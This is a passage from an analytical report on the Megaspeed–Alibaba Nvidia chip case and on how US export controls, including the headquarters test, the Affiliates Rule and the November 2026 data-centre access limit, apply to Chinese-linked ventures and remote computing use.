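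On paper, Megaspeed thus had a Singaporean owner before it imported its first GPU. It is much less clear who is behind Swiftdata. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* describes a November 2026 visit to Swiftdata's registered address, which seemed to house an interior design firm whose co-founder denied knowing either company. Swiftdata's only director, Tan Yong Pong, joined Megaspeed's board in 2023 on the day Alice Huang left it, but Huang remained chief executive. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* calls her the controlling shareholder, though company records list Swiftdata as the owner.

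C4ADS studied this ownership chain for its September 2026 report and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. That does not establish that a Chinese company or the Chinese state owns Megaspeed. Swiftdata's address also proves little, because holding companies often have no office of their own. Still, it is odd that the owner of Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia is so hard to identify.

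US investigators have been asking whether Singapore-registered Megaspeed is Chinese in practice and whether it moved chips to China, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If its ultimate parent is Chinese, its purchases would have needed a US licence even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia.

### Alibaba's advance payments

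The Alibaba subsidiary in the arrangement is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which dates from July 2023. Singapore's company register lists Alibaba Group Holding as Apex's ultimate holding company. Apex's address is a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease, and one of Apex's directors has also been a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company since 2016. Apex's accounts describe its business as "providing procurement activities".

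Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement on 8 January 2024. Its purpose does not appear in the registered documents, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting computing power. On 18 June, Apex prepaid up to $474 million under the agreement.

Megaspeed's imports began in the same month. Indonesian customs recorded 60 H200 servers on 12 June, and 30 servers with H800s entered Malaysia on 21 June. The timing suggests that Megaspeed used Apex's money to buy at least some of the hardware. But the Indonesian shipment arrived six days before the prepayment, so Megaspeed must have ordered those servers earlier, on credit or with money from another source.

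Much larger figures have since come out. They measure different things, and some of them overlap:

| Amount | What it covers | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia | Who paid for it |
| $4.2 billion | Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies | How much went to Megaspeed |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 | How much the parties delivered or paid |
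| $2.12 billion | A refundable deposit for 615 computing systems, part of the internal records | Whether Apex paid it in full |
| $1.52 billion | An order for 440 Blackwell systems, part of the internal records | Whether all of them arrived |

The import figure of about 136,000 units is the most reliable, because it comes from customs records. More than half of the units were Blackwell chips. Bloomberg calculated that these purchases were worth over a thousand times Megaspeed's cash balance in its founding year. Somebody else must have provided most of the money, and Megaspeed has not disclosed who.

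The $4.2 billion figure comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. It equals about nine-tenths of the value of Megaspeed's hardware imports, but the share Alibaba financed is unknown because the payments also went to other companies and nobody has published the split.

Reuters also reviewed the internal records, which cover 110 contract approvals. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reproduces much of Reuters' account. The approvals include equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the total may count some money twice, for example when a deposit pays for an order. Approval of a contract also does not prove that anything was delivered. The total is almost three times the recorded imports, but for these reasons the difference is unsurprising and is not evidence of missing chips.

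The two biggest published entries both involve Apex, and both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. Dividing each amount by the number of systems gives

$2.12 billion ÷ 615 = $3.45 million per system,

$1.52 billion ÷ 440 = $3.45 million per system.

INF Tech's provider in Jakarta paid about $3.1 million for each rack of 72 Blackwell chips, so these systems are probably similar racks. If all of them are, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips.

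The match between the two prices suggests that Alibaba's subsidiary put down a deposit large enough to pay in full for the 615 systems, which it did not own. Tencent, by comparison, was to pay Oracle about 30% of its lease upfront. The calculation assumes that the 615 systems cost about as much as the other 440. It could be wrong if they were a more expensive model, or if the $1.52 billion was the price of the computing service and not of the machines.

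The person close to Alibaba called the June 2024 prepayment a standard deposit for *neoclouds*, young cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. They typically wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips. This reasonably explains a deposit, but not why a customer would advance the full price.

Culper Research, an American short-seller, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, so there was good reason to treat its report with caution. The records that Reuters reviewed now support its allegation about the financing, but they don't show that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

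### What the pledge allows Apex to do

In return for the prepayment, Apex received a *pledge*, a form of security like the one the Chinese partner has over the example venture's servers. The pledge concerned Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit ($2.14 billion) at the end of 2024. Malaysian records still listed the pledge as active on 11 November 2026.

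Accounts differ on what Speedmatrix pledged. Company records obtained by The Straits Times mention specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. Bloomberg refers to shares in Speedmatrix, and the Financial Times refers to Speedmatrix's entire business. All three could be right, since lenders often take security over a company's shares as well as its assets.

A pledge changes little as long as the borrower keeps its promises. Speedmatrix owns the servers, runs them and collects the revenue, while Apex gets no votes and no share of the profits. However, such agreements usually forbid the borrower to sell the pledged property without the creditor's consent.

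If Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, such as supplying the promised computing power, Apex could enforce the pledge. A pledge over equipment would let Apex have the servers sold, as in the example venture, but a pledge over shares is more powerful because Apex could sell the whole company or possibly take it over. Whoever then held the shares could choose the directors, while the servers would stay where they were and the customers would keep their contracts.

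Like the partner in the example, Apex would have needed a US licence to take the chips itself. If Apex took over the shares instead, Alibaba would become Speedmatrix's ultimate parent, and Speedmatrix would face restrictions on buying new chips.

The pledge easily covered the first prepayment of $474 million, which was only about 22% of Speedmatrix's assets at the end of 2024. It isn't public whether the pledge also secures the later, larger deposits. There is no evidence that Apex has tried to enforce it, could veto Megaspeed's decisions or had backend access to the servers. Apex's documented influence is that of a very large customer to whom Megaspeed owed either computing power or a refund.

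### Who used the chips?

Business Today notes that the internal records don't name any end users. They also don't establish that Chinese firms used the computing power remotely, or that any hardware went to China. The contracts are good evidence that an Alibaba company paid for capacity, but they don't show whose programs ran on the GPUs.

Other sources make it likely that Alibaba itself used the chips. Bloomberg has reported that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba, and the Financial Times has reported that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major customers in Southeast Asia. The person close to Alibaba also described the deal as a rental. The evidence best supports the view that Alibaba financed computing power that it then rented, with the same legal uncertainty as the other rentals from before November 2026.

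The suspicion of smuggling rests on different evidence. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more chips than seemed to be running in its known data centres. Some chips may have been moved elsewhere, but servers can also sit in boxes for months, or in buildings that journalists haven't identified. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A credible count would do much to settle whether chips are missing, provided enough detail were published for outsiders to check it.

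### The Blackwell systems in Shanghai

Restricted Nvidia hardware has turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed, according to loan documents that Bloomberg reviewed, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The site, called the Yangtze River Delta Project, is eventually supposed to hold up to 800,000 servers.

Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan from a local bank and offered as collateral a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Bloomberg entered the serial number from the filing into a public warranty database, which listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and returned a matching model name. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack.

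A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also reported 32 servers with H200s. A third borrower, Shanghai Longjie, which has the same parent as Shuoyao, listed Supermicro and Dell servers with chips of the H100's generation. It is unclear whether those shipments had US approval.

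These filings are strong evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai. Serial numbers that match the right products are hard to explain otherwise, and a borrower that invented its collateral would be defrauding its lender.

The connection to Megaspeed is weaker. Shuoyao confirmed it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but called the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation". When Megaspeed presented its largest data centre to investors in 2024, it used an architect's image of the Shanghai project and did not name the country. 7Road, Megaspeed's original parent, acquired 16.7% of Kezhan in February 2024. The rest belongs to a Tokyo company that Alice Huang controls, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

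One shipment may have followed the suspected route. In May 2025, Kezhan received goods worth $11 million by air from Malaysia. The customs document listed them as "storage chassis", which are housings for storage servers, but gave the product code for computing servers. At $264,108 each, they cost far too much for housings and about as much as servers with H100s or H200s. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 machines, or about 330 GPUs if each held eight. The published account doesn't name the sender, so it doesn't establish that the goods came from Megaspeed or Speedmatrix.

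Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One rack, Kezhan's 32 servers and the air shipment would total well under 1,000 GPUs, or less than 1% of the 136,000 units Megaspeed imported. The true number in Shanghai may be much higher, since the loan documents list only what the companies used as collateral. None of the filings mentions Apex, and its pledge in Malaysia does not explain how a rack got to Shanghai.

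### Nvidia's vetting of its customer

Nvidia had more reason than most suppliers to know that Megaspeed's business depended on Chinese demand. It introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the chip controls took effect, according to a report in The Information cited by Bloomberg. Megaspeed later became an official Nvidia cloud partner within four days of its creation, and the Financial Times reported that it used its relationship with Alibaba to do so. Having a Chinese customer was no obstacle at the time, but four days gave Nvidia very little time to establish who owned Megaspeed, which had just passed from a Chinese parent through the British Virgin Islands to Swiftdata.

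Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China when the New York Times first reported the suspicions in October 2025, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia's lawyers had already stopped sales to Megaspeed by putting it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records.

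It is uncertain how well this worked. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June. He asked whether the list covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix received an Nvidia baseboard in November 2025, but Megaspeed sent it, so the shipment may only have moved older stock within the group. Megaspeed also bought from server makers such as the Californian company Aivres, and Nvidia's own sales ban would not automatically have bound them.

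Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, which raised the question of whether Megaspeed got special treatment. US officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales decisions.

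Senators questioned Jensen Huang about the vetting on 3 December 2026. He testified that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he learned of the sales ban, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In November 2025, five months after the ban, he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. At the hearing he defended that statement, saying Nvidia's investigations had led it to believe this at the time.

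Huang's written testimony is similarly careful. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements can be true even if Megaspeed's chips went to China, because they concern only what Nvidia and Huang believed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he did concede that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

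Lawmakers of both parties were unimpressed. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls.

### From the investigation to the Entity List

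The US government suspected Megaspeed for about two years before blacklisting it. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation. It had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling cases under the Trump administration, but has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

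Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating possible breaches of domestic law. They have had trouble getting information from Washington, and Singapore describes American help with its inquiry into AI chip deals as "limited".

The joint statement didn't explain why BIS had left Megaspeed off the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained three days earlier that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months, and that the decision lay with Commerce. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case. Diplomacy may also have contributed to the delay, because the administration had been holding back many listings to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, and Commerce had added no entities since October 2025.

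On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, its subsidiaries Speedmatrix and MSFusion, its Thai and Indonesian units, and Apex to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they are or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Nor did it name any chips, sites or recipients. It is therefore unclear whether BIS has evidence against Apex itself or listed the company because it had financed Megaspeed.

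Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. This denial does not cover the prepayments or the rentals. Megaspeed says that it complies with all applicable laws, including the US export controls. Nvidia says that it is cooperating with the congressional investigations and has handed over documents about Megaspeed.

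McGuire has argued that the listing is weaker than it looks because BIS left out a footnote, used for other companies, that covers goods made abroad with US technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson replied in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS is probably right about powerful chips, because a separate rule, explained in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, already gives it worldwide jurisdiction over them. The omission may still matter for weaker chips.

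The listing restricts new supplies but doesn't remove the servers Megaspeed already has. Malaysia may go further. Its trade ministry will tell data centres there not to host or serve any of the seven firms, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If Speedmatrix then can't deliver the computing power Apex has paid for, Apex may have grounds to enforce its pledge. But Apex would have almost no chance of getting a licence to take the servers itself.

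## When does Chinese ownership make a venture a restricted buyer?

A company with a Chinese parent needs a US licence to buy advanced GPUs, wherever it operates, which is why investigators want to know who is behind Megaspeed. A joint venture in which a Chinese company holds most of the shares almost certainly needs a licence too. If the Chinese partner holds half or less, it is unclear whether the venture needs one, because BIS's guidance doesn't explain how to identify the "ultimate parent" of a company with no majority owner. A separate rule sets an exact threshold of 50%, but it covers only ventures whose owners are on the Entity List or certain other US restriction lists. BIS has suspended that rule until January 2027.

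### The headquarters test

Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country. Until November 2026, suppliers needed a licence for all other buyers only in about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and Malaysia was not one of them. A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s for a data centre in Johor without a licence, but the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company could not.

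Companies with Chinese parents also faced a stricter review when they applied. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced the test, set a presumption of approval for shipments to countries outside Group D:5, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters inside the group.

A joint venture could meet the test if its Chinese partner counts as its ultimate parent, or if the venture itself has its headquarters in China, as it might if its managers worked in Shanghai while its servers were in Malaysia. Wholly owned subsidiaries are much easier to classify. Apex, for example, is a Singapore company whose registered ultimate holding company is Alibaba.

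### The guidance of 31 May 2026

For about a year, many companies were unsure whether BIS still applied the headquarters test. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement in another section of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes "industry-wide confusion" about what the announcement covered. Officials saw a potential loophole for Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Daily Tribune's *Washington closes chip export loophole* (2026).

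Asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 headquarters requirement, BIS answered yes. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the agency explained that it had stopped enforcing only the licence requirements that depended on the country of destination. The headquarters requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS considered it unchanged. In a June follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed that the guidance also covers computers containing the chips, so a Chinese subsidiary can't avoid the test by buying complete servers.

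Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who also criticised the Megaspeed listing, thought a great deal had changed. He said Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale", and that this was legal because BIS had never updated its regulations to state what it was enforcing. He wrote that the guidance made such shipments "illegal again", according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*.

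BIS has the better argument about the law. The requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, and an agency doesn't repeal a rule by declining to enforce it. The announcement also concerned the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this one was not new. But McGuire has a point about the practical effect. BIS had said it would not enforce a rule that now contained the requirement, and it took a year to explain the exception, so a supplier that misunderstood would have a reasonable excuse.

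The guidance also allows genuine data-centre operators to keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), takes this to include chips that arrived without a valid licence. McGuire considers the allowance an admission that such shipments took place. That would be the natural explanation, although BIS may only have wanted to reassure operators who were unsure about their purchases.

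Nobody has established how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* gives the only estimate, from a single source who told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The article's headline applies the figure to chips, but its text applies it to servers, which would mean several times as many chips. Even if the figure refers to chips, 200,000 of them would cost $8.7 billion at the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell servers in Jakarta, about $43,000 per chip. That is almost twice the value of Megaspeed's recorded imports. Purchases on that scale should have left traces in customs records, as Megaspeed's did, so the estimate needs much better evidence.

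Nvidia said the guidance confirmed its existing practice of requiring licences for companies headquartered in China. If so, the subsidiaries must have bought their chips from server makers and dealers with looser practices, or from suppliers that didn't realise who the parent was.

### Who is the ultimate parent?

BIS knew in 2023 that the test might be hard to apply, and asked the public to comment on the definition of these companies and on whether exporters could get the information they needed. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents most of the American chip industry, replied that "headquartered" was ambiguous. According to SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2024), it could refer to a simple fact, such as where a company is incorporated, or to a more subjective judgement about its links to a country.

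SIA preferred to use the place of incorporation, because exporters can look it up. It also asked whether exporters could rely on a buyer's website, whether they needed a certificate from every party, and how often they had to check again, since a company can move its headquarters without notice. SIA also wanted specific criteria for "control" if BIS meant to use it to identify parent companies.

These are the central legal questions for joint ventures, and they have no clear public answer. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), published three weeks before the SIA's comments, applies the test to companies "wherever located" but defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent". BIS's guidance of May 2026 and its follow-up in June don't define them either.

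BIS can hardly be using "headquarters" to mean only the place of incorporation. The top holding companies of Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so the SIA's definition would exempt two of the rule's most obvious targets. "Headquartered" more plausibly refers to where the company is run. On that reading, a Malaysian venture actually run from Shanghai could be a restricted buyer even if its Chinese partner held only 20% of the shares.

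The meaning of "ultimate parent" is harder to guess. If a parent must own more than half of the shares, a 50:50 venture has no parent. If the parent is the largest shareholder, a Chinese company with 40% would be the parent of a venture in which two unrelated Malaysian firms held 30% each. If the parent is whoever can direct the business, loans, vetoes and management contracts matter as well as shares.

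BIS has hinted that control matters. The National Law Review reports that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly "owned or controlled" by Chinese persons. But this requirement covers the data centre's customers, not its parent, and BIS based its 2025 Affiliates Rule on ownership alone. A control test would best fit the purpose of the headquarters rule, since a Chinese company that directs a venture can benefit from its chips however few shares it holds. It would also be the hardest test for suppliers to apply, because they rarely see the contracts between a customer's shareholders.

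An unauthorised export can be a violation even if the supplier made an honest mistake, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). A cautious supplier would therefore probably apply for a licence before selling to a 50:50 venture, or refuse the order, so the uncertainty mainly helps ventures that can find a less cautious supplier.

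### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List used to cover only the organisations it named. A legally separate subsidiary of a listed firm could still buy American goods, provided it was not acting for its parent. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms together own at least 50%. The rule also covers companies owned to the same extent by firms on the US list of military end users or by some firms under Treasury sanctions. BIS modelled it on Treasury's own 50% rule.

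The rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a venture and another owned 20%, the venture would be restricted even though neither had a majority, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*. In a chain of companies, the calculation starts again at each level. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and ownership, gives the example of two listed firms that own 35% and 15% of Company C, which in turn owns 50% of Company D. Company C is restricted because the stakes add up to 50%, and Company D is restricted because a restricted company owns half of it. The listed firms' combined economic interest in Company D is only

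0.50 × 0.50 = 25%.

Yet if the listed firms held 49% of Company C, which owned all of Company D, they would have a 49% interest in Company D and the rule would cover neither company. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't closely track who benefits from a company.

Restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own. Apex has been on the Entity List since November 2026, but this doesn't restrict its parent, Alibaba. The rule also excludes companies in the United States, even if listed firms own them completely.

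BIS applied the rule for only about six weeks before suspending it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In return, Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension of the rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 5 November 2026, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, when the truce now expires, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Whether the rule then takes effect again probably depends more on the trade talks than on any view about joint ventures.

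During the suspension, the older standard applies and exporters must continue their usual checks, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent notes in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The Affiliates Rule also required exporters to work out the exact stake of any listed owner and apply for a licence if they couldn't. That duty is probably suspended too, because it is in Part 732 of the regulations and the suspension covers the rule's changes to that part, though Crowell & Moring maintains that it still applies.

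The suspension of the Affiliates Rule may also explain why BIS named Megaspeed's subsidiaries individually. If the rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed would have automatically restricted any foreign subsidiary in which it held at least half of the shares.

### The example venture with five different stakes

The example venture has two owners, a Malaysian company with no Chinese shareholders and a Chinese company whose stake varies. Its managers work in Malaysia. The Affiliates Rule column for a listed partner shows the result if BIS ends the rule's suspension.

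| Chinese stake | Headquarters test, listed or unlisted partner | Affiliates Rule, unlisted partner | Affiliates Rule, listed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Restricted | Not covered | Restricted |
| 60% | Almost certainly restricted | Not covered | Restricted |
| 50% | Unclear | Not covered | Restricted |
| 49% | Probably not restricted, unless control counts | Not covered | Not covered, but a warning sign |
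| 20% | Probably not restricted, unless control counts | Not covered | Not covered, but probably a warning sign |

With an unlisted partner, only the headquarters test matters. If the Chinese company owns 100% of the venture, it is the only possible parent. At 60% it has a majority, and the venture could avoid restriction only if BIS used a control test and the Chinese company had given up control by contract. At 50% neither owner can outvote the other, so BIS might conclude that the venture has two ultimate parents, one of them Chinese, or that it has none. At 49% the Malaysian company has the majority and is the most natural parent. Reducing the Chinese stake from 49% to 20% makes no difference if BIS counts shares, but it could matter if BIS looks at control, since a bigger minority stake usually brings more board seats.

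Whether a partner is listed matters most clearly when it owns exactly 50% of the venture. The Affiliates Rule would restrict the venture at that level, but it is unclear whether the headquarters test does. Above 50%, the headquarters test already restricts the venture's chip purchases, and the Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to other American goods. The Affiliates Rule could also cover a venture with several listed shareholders, even if none held a large enough stake to be its parent.

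A listed partner with a 49% stake would be just under the threshold, but, as Mondaq explains, BIS treats a significant minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control as a "red flag". Suppliers must investigate and resolve red flags before they ship. BIS doesn't appear to have set a minimum for "significant", so a 20% stake might also count. A red flag doesn't make the venture a restricted buyer, and the supplier could still sell to it if it had good grounds to believe that the goods were not for the listed partner.

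When BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, it temporarily allowed some shipments to joint ventures between a listed company and an unlisted partner from the United States or certain friendly countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates*. Malaysia is not in either of the eligible country groups, so the example venture would not have qualified.

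GDS's declining stake in DayOne shows how a company can move between these categories. When GDS held 52.7%, it was almost certainly the ultimate parent. After GDS's stake fell to 35.6% and it lost its board majority, DayOne probably left the restricted group, unless BIS treats the largest shareholder as the parent regardless of its stake. The change may not have mattered much to DayOne, whose customers bring their own servers, but it would matter a great deal to a company that bought GPUs.

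The November 2026 rule made these distinctions less important in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips going to or within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever owns the buyer. The example venture would therefore need one for new H100s even if its Chinese partner sold all its shares. The ownership test still matters for purchases before 19 November 2026, and in countries such as Japan and Norway where ordinary buyers don't need a licence. BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, so ownership may also affect its decision, and a Chinese parent is unlikely to help.

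Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new country requirement if the supplier files monthly reports on the shipments. The undefined terms therefore now determine who gets an exemption as well as who faces a restriction. If an American company and a Chinese company each owned half of a data centre in Malaysia, both might count as its ultimate parent. The American parent would exempt the data centre from the country-based licence requirement, but presumably not from the separate requirement based on the Chinese parent.

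### Control by contract

A test based on shares can fail to identify the company in charge of a venture, as AMD's Chinese ventures show. A majority test would make AMD the parent of the venture in which it held 51%, although AMD could not direct that venture's business alone. The Affiliates Rule would not cover the venture, because the Chinese partner's 49% stake is one percentage point below the threshold. BIS avoided the problem in 2019 by adding both ventures to the Entity List by name.

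In the example venture with its original 20% stake, the Chinese partner's funding, reserved GPU-hours and any management contract add nothing to its shareholding. These contracts could therefore never bring the venture under the Affiliates Rule, even if the partner were on the Entity List. National Law Review states that control through board seats or management rights is not enough. Under the headquarters test, the result depends on whether BIS would regard the contracts as making the partner the venture's parent.

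A Chinese company could also hold no shares. Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and its pledge over Speedmatrix don't count as ownership unless Apex takes over the shares, so a share-based test would treat Apex like an ordinary customer.

Some of these arrangements may still be unlawful despite the gaps. According to BIS guidance that Kharon quotes, if a venture acts as a front or agent to get a listed company goods it couldn't buy itself, both would probably be breaking the export rules. This applies even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. A purchase could also be unlawful if an unlisted Chinese partner was the real buyer and the venture only lent its name. In both cases, investigators would need evidence about the particular purchase as well as the shareholdings. The November 2026 rule adds a separate requirement that depends on who uses the computing power.

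BIS could close much of the gap by stating that control through contracts makes a company an ultimate parent, but it would have to decide which contracts count. Few people would call Meta the parent of the Hyperion venture just because it manages the construction and will use the whole campus. Banks also routinely demand vetoes and collateral. If any one of these powers were enough, a data centre with a Chinese lender might become a restricted buyer, and suppliers would have to examine every customer's finances. If BIS required several together, lawyers could design ventures that stayed just below the limit, as they can with a 49% stake.

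## When does Chinese use of the computing power need a licence?

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States, whoever owns it, has needed a US licence before it starts giving Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre that a Chinese company would mainly use. The example venture could therefore buy its 4,000 H100s lawfully, count as Malaysian under every ownership test, and still break the rules by letting its Chinese partner use more than about 760 of them without a licence.

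### Remote use before November 2026

BIS long treated renting out a computer as a service, not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use servers in Malaysia even if shipping those servers to it would have required a licence.

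The October 2023 rule made this less certain. It required a licence to ship advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. That clearly covers a chip that Alibaba buys for its own office in Singapore but, as National Law Review points out, the rule didn't state whether it also covers a chip that a Malaysian company buys and rents to Alibaba. The growth of such rentals suggests that most companies thought it didn't.

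The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have limited rentals mainly by restricting how many chips most countries could get. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies. For many other countries, BIS would normally have approved applications up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Each buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The example venture has 63.3 million TPP, so it would have had to spread its purchases over three calendar years to make them all without a licence.

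The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. This would have restricted some training for Chinese customers, because the finished model would have needed its own licence. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

At the same time, BIS warned in a policy statement that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider that trains AI models for a Chinese company was a red flag, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises the statement. A foreign company that trained a model with such potential uses for a Chinese customer could be added to the Entity List. BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power roughly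 7,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, so the example venture would have been too small for this extra scrutiny.

These warnings didn't ban any sales. If a Chinese shopping company wanted to train a customer-service model in Johor, the supplier could check the request, find no military use and go ahead, so large rentals remained common until November 2026.

### How the new limit works

The November rule is an *interim final rule*, so it took effect immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual remark as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

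The new section 744.24 formally regulates hardware, like the older controls. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with access to more than 12 million TPP. This applies to data centres everywhere except the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. "Chinese companies" includes foreign subsidiaries with a Chinese ultimate parent. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other Country Group D:5 countries.

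Only the computing power that these customers can use counts towards the limit, not the size of the data centre. If the Chinese partner in the example venture uses 18% of the GPUs, it has

720 × 15,824 = 11.4 million TPP,

which is under the limit. At 20%, it has

800 × 15,824 = 12.7 million TPP,

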